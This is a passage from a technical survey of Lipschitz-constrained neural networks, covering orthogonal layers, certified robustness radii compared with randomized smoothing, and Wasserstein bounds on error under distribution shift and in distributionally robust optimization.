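| Block reflector (BRO) | $I-2\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1}\theta^\top$ |
| Almost-orthogonal (AOL) | $\theta D^{-1/2}$, with $D_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert\theta^\top\theta\rvert_{ij}$ |
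| Convex potential (CPL) | $x-\frac{2}{\Vert\theta\Vert_2^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b)$ |

The exponential and Cayley maps produce orthogonal matrices because the eigenvalues of $A$ are imaginary, of the form $it$, and both $e^{it}$ and $(1-it)/(1+it)$ have absolute value 1. For a 2 by 2 matrix, the exponential gives a rotation by the angle $t$ and the Cayley map a rotation by $2\arctan t$, up to direction. The Cayley map therefore never reaches a half turn. In general, as Luo and colleagues note, it cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with $-1$ as an eigenvalue.

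AOL only guarantees a norm of at most 1. By the choice of $D$, each diagonal entry of $D-\theta^\top\theta$ is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalue, so $\theta D^{-1/2}$ cannot lengthen any vector. If the columns of $\theta$ are orthogonal, AOL scales them to length 1.

CPL shows that ReLU can keep the gradient's length after all, if a residual connection surrounds it. With one hidden unit, the layer returns $x$ unchanged when the unit is off and reflects $x$ in a hyperplane when it is on. In one dimension with zero bias it computes

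$$x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|,$$

which has constant 1.

### Orthogonal convolutions

Making the reshaped kernel orthogonal does not make a convolution orthogonal, because patches overlap. The Cayley and BRO methods make the small matrix at each frequency orthogonal. Both need Fourier transforms in every layer, and the resulting filters can be as large as the image. SOC avoids the transforms by applying a skew-symmetric convolution $A$ several times and summing the results as in the power series for $\exp(A)$, but it has to repeat this for every input and truncate the series.

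*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states that a convolution acting on one channel at a time preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or $-1$, so that it only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. In one dimension, if a kernel has two or more nonzero weights, the outermost being $a$ and $c$, it can be shifted against itself until only these two overlap. Preserving all lengths requires the kernel to be orthogonal to this shifted copy, so $ac$ must be zero, but $a$ and $c$ are both nonzero. This argument needs an image wide enough that the shifted kernel doesn't wrap around and overlap elsewhere, a condition missing from the published theorem. On a circle of length 3, for example, the kernel $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ preserves all lengths with three nonzero weights.

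LipNeXt therefore uses no learned filters. Each block multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the channels by one pixel (some in each of the four directions), and multiplies by the transpose of that matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

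LipNeXt trains its orthogonal matrices directly. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix, so the product stays orthogonal. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough, and the algorithm removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

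A transformer's attention layer uses dot products to compute weights from its input, then applies them to that same input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast and it has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Replacing the dot products with other measures of similarity fixes this, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Certified accuracy

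Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. The next table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures in percent, with pixel values from 0 to 1. BRONet is a 2025 network built from BRO layers. "Generated" means the training data also included images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | $r=36/255$ | $r=72/255$ | $r=108/255$ |
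|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For ImageNet, they trained separate networks for a small and a large radius:

| Network | Parameters | Clean | $r=36/255$ | Clean | $r=1$ |
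|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

LipNeXt has a large advantage at radius 1, but at the small radius it is only half a point ahead of the BRONet trained with generated images, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

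The main rival is randomized smoothing. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an input and predicts the class that an ordinary network returns most often. This method also relies on a Lipschitz constant. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the noisy input gets a given class and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has constant $1/\sigma$, whatever the network. With $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two most frequent classes, the certified radius is

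$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ plays the same role as the logit in logistic regression. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the certified radius is 1.16. The Lipschitz constant of $p$ itself, $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, would give a certified radius of only 0.61.

Smoothing certifies far more of ImageNet than LipNeXt does. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 37% at radius 1, with 57% clean accuracy. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) added a diffusion model that removes the noise before classification, and certified 71% at radius 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a radius less than a third as large.

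Randomized smoothing estimates class probabilities by sampling, so it needs more computation and its certificates hold only with a chosen confidence. Even if every sample gets the same class, 1,000 samples certify a radius of at most $2.46\,\sigma$ at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 samples at most $3.81\,\sigma$. Hu and colleagues object that the computation limits most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer and that even a 0.1% failure rate is too high for critical uses. A Lipschitz certificate takes one pass through the network and, apart from rounding errors, has no failure rate.

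### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 are still less accurate than ordinary ones. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of ImageNet correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 57%. Researchers disagree about whether the constraint itself causes this gap.

Requiring a small Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy, because dividing all the logits of any network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 and the same predictions. Accuracy can fall only if the network must also have large margins.

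Hein and Andriushchenko argued that large margins and a small global constant do not go together. In their view the ideal robust classifier is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply in between, so its global constant is high even though it is flat around the data. Leino and colleagues prove that another function can always take its place. Suppose that local constants certify a finite set of inputs at radius $\varepsilon$, and let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the inputs with each of two predictions. Any point of $S_+$ is more than $2\varepsilon$ from any point of $S_-$, because otherwise the point halfway between them would need both predictions. Their proof measures the distance to a boundary between the two sets, but a simpler function will do:

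$$g(x)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,S_-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,S_+)\big).$$

The distance to a set has Lipschitz constant 1, so $g$ has constant at most 1. Since $g$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ on $S_+$ and is below $-\varepsilon$ on $S_-$, the global constant certifies every input in both sets at radius $\varepsilon$.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune et al., 2021) similarly concludes that networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can fit arbitrarily complicated decision boundaries, and so are as expressive as ordinary classifiers. This does not show how well such functions classify new data. For instance, the sign of $g$ is the label of the nearest training image, and comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to recognize photographs.

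It also matters whether an architecture can approximate all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Sorting networks can, but Brau and colleagues point out that the proof uses $\ell_\infty$ norms and does not carry over directly to the Euclidean norm. There is also a proof for residual ReLU networks with constant 1, but only for networks with a single output.

Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) gives a limit that depends on the number of parameters. Take $n$ training examples with $d$ input entries, scaled so that a typical input has length about 1, and labels that contain some random noise. If a network with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise level, which means that it has memorized part of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

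$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the weights are not astronomically large and that the inputs are spread out in the way that, for example, random points on a sphere are.

On such inputs, the values of a fixed function with constant $L$ typically differ from their average by only about $L/\sqrt d$. The probability that the function matches the noise in $n$ labels by chance is therefore about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, leaving out constants. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them can match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Fitting $n$ noisy labels with a constant of order 1 therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, compared with about $n$ when the constant is unrestricted.

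The function $g$ is consistent with this because it stores all the training images and so uses about $nd$ numbers. The bound doesn't seem to explain today's accuracy gap. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 entries each, so for a network with 64 million parameters the square root is about 1.5. A CIFAR-10 image has length around 30 when pixels run from 0 to 1, so a score that moves between $-1$ and 1 with this slope would have certified radii of around 20. The radii in the tables are more than 40 times smaller. This comparison is rough because of the hidden factors and because real images are not spread out like random points.

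The loss has a more direct effect. Ordinary networks can scale their logits as training requires, but a network with Lipschitz constant 1 cannot, so the loss has to set the scale by dividing the logits by a temperature $t$ before the softmax. With two classes, an example whose correct logit leads by $m$ is weighted in the gradient in proportion to $1/(1+e^{m/t})$. At $t=0.1$, an example that the network gets wrong by 0.5 has 148 times the weight of one that it gets right by 0.5, so training concentrates on fixing mistakes. At $t=1$, it has only 1.6 times the weight, so training keeps widening margins that are already positive, even if this leaves some mistakes uncorrected.

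This is why *Pay attention to your loss* attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness largely to the loss's settings. The AOL network in the CIFAR-10 table fits this account. Its developers added the temperature to their loss, and it has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the networks trained without generated images.

The experiments suggest that accuracy depends on both the training data and the required radius. Adding generated images to the training data raised the clean accuracy of the same 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 85.0% to 88.2% and its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, with no change to the constraint. Without generated images, going from 64 million to 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a sign of overfitting. On ImageNet, training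 the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 reduced its clean accuracy from 57% to 41%. Certifying large radii reduces accuracy with current methods, but nobody has shown that this is unavoidable.

### What a Euclidean certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. For a new image without a label, the certificate does not show whether it is correct.

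The certified changes are also small. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by up to 36 of its 255 steps. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by only about 0.65 of a step. Brightening the whole image by one step is a change of length $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.22$, which is outside the radius. On ImageNet, even a radius of 1 allows only about 0.66 of a step per value when the change is spread evenly. A slight shift or rotation of a picture changes many pixels by a lot, so it usually falls far outside these radii.

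Dividing the Euclidean radius by $\sqrt d$ gives a certified radius for $\ell_\infty$ changes, in which every pixel may move by up to the same small amount. The digit network's median radius of 1.02 becomes 0.036. Tsuzuku and colleagues report that a method designed for $\ell_\infty$ changes certified more than 94% of the digits at a radius of 0.1 on a network of the same shape. Euclidean distance makes little sense for text, where inputs are discrete, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant with respect to an edit distance. The radius is then a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

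A certificate is sound only if the program computes it correctly. If the program computes norms by power iteration rather than Gram iteration, every radius may be too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which GloRo's reference implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the test images. LipNeXt trains in 16-bit arithmetic, so its matrices are orthogonal only up to rounding errors, which a strict proof would also have to account for.

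## Bounding the error on shifted data

A certified radius applies to one prediction at a time. When a model runs on data from a different hospital or camera, many inputs change together, some much more than others, and the average error may rise. The Lipschitz constant of the loss also bounds this rise, given a measure of the distance between the two distributions.

### The Wasserstein-1 distance

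The Wasserstein-1 distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each point $x$ to each point $x'$. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of pairs $(x,x')$ in which $x$ follows $P$ and $x'$ follows $Q$, and

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_\gamma\ \mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\|x-x'\|.$$

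Let $P$ put half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and let $Q$ put half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves everything one step to the right. Another moves half the mass from 0 to 2 and leaves the rest in place. Both move the mass an average distance of 1.

To show that no plan is cheaper, take any function $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$. For every plan,

$$\big|\mathbb E_Q\,g-\mathbb E_P\,g\big|\le\mathbb E_\gamma|g(x')-g(x)|\le L\;\mathbb E_\gamma\|x'-x\|.$$

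The left-hand side doesn't depend on the plan, so choosing the cheapest one gives

$$\big|\mathbb E_Q\,g-\mathbb E_P\,g\big|\le L\;W_1(P,Q).$$

In the example, $g(x)=x$ has constant 1 and averages of 0.5 and 1.5, so the distance is at least 1.

Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality adds that the best such $g$ always closes the gap:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{L(g)\le1}\big(\mathbb E_P\,g-\mathbb E_Q\,g\big).$$

Therefore, no bound smaller than $L\,W_1(P,Q)$ can hold for every function with Lipschitz constant $L$. Duality also lets us estimate $W_1(P,Q)$ from below by training a network with Lipschitz constant 1 to maximize the difference between its averages under $P$ and $Q$. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, networks with sorting activations gave tighter lower bounds than ReLU networks. The function $g$ that maximizes this difference has slope 1 almost everywhere, and ReLU networks with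 capped layer norms can match that only if they are linear.

### From distance to error

If $g$ is a model's loss, the inequality bounds how much the expected loss can change. The same argument holds for labelled data if each input keeps its label when it moves.

The probability predicted by the logistic model with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=0$ has Euclidean Lipschitz constant 1.25, and the absolute loss $|y-h(x)|$ has the same constant in $x$. If every input moves by 0.1 in the same direction, the transport plan that follows this movement has an average distance of 0.1. No plan has a smaller average distance, because the mean input also moves by 0.1. The expected loss therefore rises by at most $1.25\cdot0.1=0.125$.

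How close the rise comes to this limit depends on where the data lie. If all the inputs have label 0 and cross the decision boundary from $(-0.03,-0.04)$ to $(0.03,0.04)$, as in the earlier worked example, the loss rises by 0.124. If they all have label 1 and move from $(0.6,0.8)$ towards the decision boundary by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.0043, from 0.0067 to 0.0110, which is about 1/29 of the limit.

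Since the distance is an average, it also allows large changes to a few inputs. Moving 1% of the inputs by 10 gives the same distance as moving all of them by 0.1. The absolute loss lies between 0 and 1, so moving only 1% of the inputs cannot raise the average loss by more than 0.01.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Inputs don't always keep their labels. In a new hospital, patients may be older (covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs), or the same symptoms may point to a different disease (concept shift, a change in how labels depend on inputs). Chen and Xia bound the error on the new data, called the target, by the error on the old data, called the source, plus one term for each kind of shift:

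$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_S+L_h\,L'_\ell\,S_{\text{cov}}+L_\ell\,S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

Here $L_h$ is a Lipschitz bound for the model, $L'_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the prediction, and $L_\ell$ is its Lipschitz constant in the label. For the absolute loss, $L'_\ell = L_\ell = 1$.

The covariate shift is a transport cost with an added penalty,

$$S_{\text{cov}}=\inf_\gamma\big\{\mathbb E_\gamma\|x_S-x_T\|+\beta\,H(\gamma)\big\},$$

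where $H(\gamma)$ is the relative entropy between the plan and a purely random pairing of source and target inputs. For $\beta=0$ this is the Wasserstein-1 distance. The best plan, $\gamma^*$, also defines the concept shift. For each pair of inputs that it matches, one takes the Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution of labels at $x_S$ and that at $x_T$, then averages over all pairs.

The proof matches labels as well as inputs. For a source example $(x_S,y_S)$ and its target partner $(x_T,y_T)$, the two losses differ by at most

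$$L_\ell\,|y_S-y_T|+L'_\ell\,L_h\,\|x_S-x_T\|.$$

Averaging over all matched examples gives the theorem. The entropy term is never negative, so including it keeps the bound valid.

The penalty is included because more than one plan may minimize the transport cost. In the example with mass at 0, 1 and 2, let the source labels be 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, and the target labels 1 at $x=1$ and 0 at $x=2$. Moving all the mass one step to the right changes every label, so the concept shift is 1. Moving the mass at 0 to 2 and leaving the rest in place changes no labels, so the concept shift is 0. Both plans have the same transport cost. Any $\beta>0$ selects an equal mixture of the two, with a concept shift of 0.5.

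The proof holds for every plan, so one could choose the plan that minimizes the sum of the two terms. In this example, that would remove the concept term. Chen and Xia instead choose the plan from the inputs alone, which separates the two kinds of shift clearly but can make the sum larger than necessary.

Their starting point was a 2019 bound by Zhao and colleagues for binary classification with the absolute loss. As Chen and Xia restate it, that bound has no Lipschitz constant. Its covariate term depends on how well a certain family of sets, built from pairs of models, can tell the two input distributions apart. Its concept term compares the labelling functions of source and target, $f_S$ and $f_T$, at the same input:

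$$\min\big\{\mathbb E_S|f_S-f_T|,\ \mathbb E_T|f_S-f_T|\big\}.$$

If the source inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the target inputs between 2 and 3, the data don't determine the source function between 2 and 3 or the target function between 0 and 1, so neither average has a definite value. Chen and Xia avoid this by comparing labels at matched pairs of inputs, one from the source data and one from the target data. They also allow random labels, regression and other losses.

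The matching counts some pure covariate shift as concept shift. Suppose the true labels in both domains are soft labels given by $\sigma(w^\top x)$ with $w=(3,4)$, and the model is the same function, so its error is zero everywhere. If all the inputs move by 0.1 across the decision boundary, the covariate term with $\beta=0$ is 0.125. The labels at matched inputs differ by up to 0.124, so the concept term is almost as large, even though the labels depend on the inputs in the same way in both domains. The older concept term is zero here.

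### Four tests of the bound

Chen and Xia's algorithm, DataShifts, estimates both shifts from samples and adds up the bound. They tested it with the absolute loss and $\beta=0.2$ on three practical tasks, and compared it with the older bound on synthetic data:

| Task | Where they measured the shift | Part of the model that needs a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Enzyme stability | 20 input features | Three-layer perceptron, bounded by LipSDP |
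| ColoredMNIST | 128-dimensional representation | Last layer of a small convolutional network |
| PACS | 2,048-dimensional representation | Last layer of a ResNet-50 |
| Synthetic data | 10 input features | Logistic regression |

The enzyme data come from a Kaggle competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. They cover about 9,000 mutations in 180 enzyme families. Chen and Xia trained on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. Most of the bounds were slightly larger than the measured errors. The concept term was large, and Chen and Xia say this is why thousands of participants failed to find a model that worked on new families.

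ColoredMNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits whose colours relate to their labels differently in each domain. PACS contains 9,991 images of objects in several styles. Chen and Xia trained networks on each dataset with ordinary training and with two methods, CORAL and MMD, designed to make the representations of different domains alike. They computed the bound at 50 checkpoints in each training run. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error well, and networks trained with CORAL or MMD tended to have lower bounds and lower errors. On PACS, the bound was looser but still rose and fell with the error within each run.

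In the synthetic test, the source inputs follow a 10-dimensional normal distribution, and logistic functions produce the labels in both domains. One series of target domains shifts the inputs, and the others rotate the labelling function's weight vector or change its bias. As each change grew, Chen and Xia's bound became tighter than the older one. They attribute this to the older bound's concept term being undefined where the inputs of the two domains don't overlap. That cannot be the reason here, because both normal distributions cover the whole space and the term is therefore well defined.

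A tighter bound can still be far from the error. When only the inputs shifted, the test error hardly changed because the learner had almost learned the true function, but the bound's covariate term still grows in proportion to the distance.

### Why the plotted bound is not a certificate

The theorem uses the distance between the true distributions, but the plots use estimates of it, and this distance is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. The obvious estimate, called the plug-in estimate, is the distance between two samples. Suppose both samples come from the same standard normal distribution in 70 dimensions. The true distance is 0, but two random points are typically about $\sqrt{140}\approx11.8$ apart, and even the best matching pairs most points with distant ones. This upward bias shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions, so halving it in 70 dimensions takes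 about $10^{21}$ times as much data.

Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample into halves, $S'$ and $S''$ for the source and $T'$ and $T''$ for the target. They estimate the squared distance as

$$\tfrac12\big[W(S',T')^2+W(S'',T'')^2-W(S',S'')^2-W(T',T'')^2\big].$$

The last two terms measure the distance that arises from sampling alone. Subtracting squares makes sense because, in high dimensions, a random difference is nearly perpendicular to a fixed shift, so their squared lengths approximately add. In simulations with 70 dimensions, the corrected estimate stayed close to the true distance.

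However, the corrected estimate is less safe for a guarantee, because it can be too low, and the calculated bound may then fall below the true error. The plug-in estimate is usually too high. A theorem shows that the corrected estimate converges to the true distance, but only for $\beta=0$ and only if the sample size grows at least like $(1/\epsilon)^{d+2}$ for an error of $\epsilon$. With $d=20$ features and $\epsilon=0.1$, the required sample size is $10^{22}$ times a constant, while an average enzyme family has about 50 mutations, or 25 in each half.

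The convergence theorem for the concept shift, by contrast, requires $\beta>0$. No value of $\beta$ gives both guarantees, and the experiments with $\beta=0.2$ have only the one for the concept shift. The choice of $\beta$ seems to matter little in practice, since both estimates for one ColoredMNIST model varied by about 1% for $\beta$ between 0.001 and 0.2.

The estimated concept shift is also biased upward if the labels are noisy, because it compares single labels rather than distributions of labels. In a simulation with a true concept shift of 1, the bias was 0.14 when the noise in both domains had a standard deviation of 0.5. It rose to 0.49 at a standard deviation of 1 and to 10.3 at a standard deviation of 10. The upward bias loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

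A more basic limitation is that DataShifts needs labels from the target domain to estimate the concept shift. With those labels, one can measure the model's error directly, so the bound is more useful for finding out why a model fails than for predicting whether it will. The bound and the test error also both depend on the target labels, which makes their agreement in the plots less surprising.

Measuring the shift in a network's representation avoids the hardest part of the calculation, because only the last layer then needs a Lipschitz constant. But the result doesn't measure how far the images have changed. A small change in the pixels could move the representation a long way, and ruling that out would require a small Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers. The product bound for ResNet-50 is far too large.

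The size of the covariate shift in a representation and the Lipschitz constant of the last layer both depend on the representation's scale, so only their product is comparable between networks.

### The worst distribution within a radius

No samples of the new data are available before deployment. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization therefore minimizes the worst expected loss over all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data. There are infinitely many such distributions, but *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that under mild conditions the problem reduces to a finite convex program.

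Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, worked out the logistic case. Let the training examples be $(x_i,y_i)$ with labels $\pm1$, let $m_i=y_i\,w^\top x_i$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the radius. If inputs may move but labels may not change, the worst expected loss is exactly

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\varepsilon\,\|w\|_*.$$

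This is the ordinary loss plus a standard regularizer. The radius is the regularization weight, and the norm on the inputs determines the penalty. Protecting against $\ell_\infty$ changes gives the $\ell_1$ penalty, which tends to set many weights to zero.

One direction of the proof follows from duality. The logistic loss has Lipschitz constant $\|w\|_*$ in the input, so moving probability mass by an average distance of $\varepsilon$ raises the expected loss by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$.

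The other direction requires distributions that come arbitrarily close to this limit. We can construct them by moving a tiny share of the mass very far in the worst direction. For example, with $w=(3,4)$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a single training example on the decision boundary, the loss starts at 0.693 and the limit on its increase is 0.5.

| Share of the mass that moves | Distance | Increase in the loss |
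|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.281 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.431 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.493 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.499 |

The logistic loss is almost linear for badly misclassified inputs, so a distant input adds nearly its distance times $\|w\|_*$ to the loss. The same construction works for any number of examples.

In the worst case, therefore, a few inputs move absurdly far, rather than many moving slightly. If every input may move by at most 0.1, as in the certificates for individual predictions, the increase is only 0.281. If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, they can't move that far, so the formula is still an upper bound but no longer exact in general.

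### Labels that may be wrong

Fixed labels amount to the assumption that the training labels are exact. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues relax this by letting a label flip at a cost of $\kappa$, as if flipping it were the same as moving the input by that distance. To find the worst case, put a price $\lambda$ on each unit of transport. If $\lambda\ge\|w\|_*$, moving an input never raises the loss by more than it costs. If $\lambda$ is any lower, moving it ever farther brings an unlimited profit, so the price must be at least $\|w\|_*$. (Their Lemma 1 prints $-\infty$ for this second case, but the proof correctly arrives at $+\infty$.)

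Flipping the label of example $i$ changes its loss from $\log(1+e^{-m_i})$ to $\log(1+e^{m_i})$, an increase of exactly $m_i$. It costs $\lambda\kappa$. The worst expected loss is therefore

$$\min_{\lambda\ge\|w\|_*}\ \lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-m_i}\big)+\max(0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa)\Big].$$

At $\lambda=\|w\|_*$, the new term penalizes examples that lie on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of more than $\kappa$. With $w=(3,4)$ and $\kappa=1$, an example with $m_i=8$ is 1.6 from the boundary and adds 3 to the sum. A budget of $\varepsilon$ allows at most a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of the labels to be flipped. If more than this share of the examples lie on the correct side at a distance of more than $\kappa$, the minimum is at a higher $\lambda$. As $\kappa$ grows, the new term disappears, which leaves the formula for fixed labels.

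The 2015 paper compares the resulting classifiers on small datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions over 100 random trials:

| Data | No regularization | Labels fixed | Label flips at $\kappa=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
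| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 93.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 96.7 |

Allowing label flips gained another 0.3 to 1 percentage points over ordinary regularization. It had a larger effect on the worst losses. For the digits 4 and 9, the average over the worst part of the loss distribution fell from 8.7 without regularization to 1.45 with fixed labels and 1.09 with flips. All the test data came from the same source as the training data, so these results show that the method reduces overfitting but don't test how well it works on shifted data.

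### Neural networks

For neural networks, the exact formula becomes an upper bound. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that with fixed labels, the worst expected loss is at most the ordinary loss plus

$$\varepsilon\,L_\ell'\prod_k L(\rho_k)\,\|M_k\|,$$

where $M_k$ are the weight matrices, $\rho_k$ the activation functions and $L'_\ell$ the constant of the loss in the network's output. This is the radius times the product bound, which can be many times the true Lipschitz constant.

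Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, the worst-case loss would not in general equal the bound. It reaches the bound only if probability mass can move along paths where the loss rises at its maximum rate throughout. Logistic loss allows this because it keeps rising linearly, but a network's loss may rise that steeply only in a small region.

For example, take the logistic model with absolute loss, all the data at $(0.6,0.8)$ with label 1, and a radius of 0.1. The Lipschitz constant of 1.25 limits the increase in loss to 0.125. The worst distribution moves 7.4% of the mass by about 1.35, just past the boundary, and increases the loss by 0.063. Moving that mass farther would use more of the radius for little gain, because its loss is already close to 1. Moving all the mass by 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.0043, as before.

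Raising the transport distance to a power $p>1$ penalizes long moves more heavily. With a radius of 0.1, 1% of the mass can move by 10 when $p=1$, but only by 1 when $p=2$. For $p>1$ and a small radius, the worst case therefore depends mostly on the slopes of the loss near the data. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Principled Learning Method for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Local Perturbations* that the exact worst case is intractable except in a few simple settings. For smooth losses, they approximate it by the ordinary loss plus the radius times an average (the root mean square for $p=2$) of the gradient norms at the training points.

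This penalty is easy to compute, but it is not an upper bound. For the data at $(0.6,0.8)$ it gives $0.1\cdot0.033=0.0033$, which is less than the 0.0043 from moving everything by 0.1. The theorem also requires a differentiable loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

For training, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* replaces the product of the layer norms with a constant times their sum, which is a convex penalty. Its algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the loss and a step that shrinks the weights. The printed shrinking step for the spectral norm is wrong. It subtracts $\eta$ from every singular value, which is the correct step for penalizing their sum. For the spectral norm, the step should lower only the largest singular values, by $\eta$ in total. With singular values 3 and 1 and $\eta=1$, the correct result is 2 and 1, but the printed formula gives 2 and 0, which wrongly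 removes a direction from the weight matrix.

### Choosing the radius

The radius $\varepsilon$ must be large enough for the worst case to include the distribution on which the model will be used, but too large a radius prevents the model from learning. With fixed labels, the best weight vector is zero once $\varepsilon$ reaches half the length of the average of $y_ix_i$. In a simulation from the 2015 paper with ten features and label flips at $\kappa=1$, the weights were almost zero at a radius of 0.1, so every prediction was close to 50%, with a loss of $\log2\approx0.69$.

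The original guarantee came from making the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst expected loss over the ball is then at least the true expected loss. For light-tailed data with $n$ features and $N$ training examples, the required radius shrinks like $N^{-1/n}$. With ten features, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. The formula also has constants that the theorem doesn't specify, so it doesn't give a usable radius. In practice, one can choose the radius on held-out data, like any other regularization weight.

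Much smaller radii can be enough. In simulations with ten normally distributed features, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues found that the worst expected loss exceeded the test loss in 95% of runs at a radius of about 0.2 for 10 training examples, 0.02 for 100 and 0.003 for 1,000. They interpret this percentage as the probability that the ball contains the true distribution, but a ball of radius 0.003 is far too small to contain it. They measured distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and even at the centre of the distribution, the nearest of 1,000 random points is typically about 0.65 away. The bound on the loss still held because it has to hold only for the model's own loss, not for every possible function.

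Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, prove that a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$ is enough, whatever the number of features, for the worst expected loss over the ball to be at least the true expected loss. This holds with high probability for all models in the family at once. Earlier results of this kind covered linear models, or needed smooth losses and other restrictive assumptions. Le and Malick require only that the data and parameters lie in closed, bounded sets and that the loss has a finite Lipschitz constant in both, so ReLU networks and max pooling qualify.

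The guarantee requires a sample size that is far out of reach for large networks. The radius must exceed $\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ is at least 48 times the product of the largest possible loss and a measure of the family's complexity. For a network with $p$ parameters, this complexity is proportional to $\sqrt p$. The theorem also requires $N$ to exceed at least $16\alpha^2/\rho_{\text{crit}}^2$. If the largest loss, the critical radius $\rho_{\text{crit}}$ and the factor in front of $\sqrt p$ were all 1, this minimum would be about 37,000 training examples per parameter.

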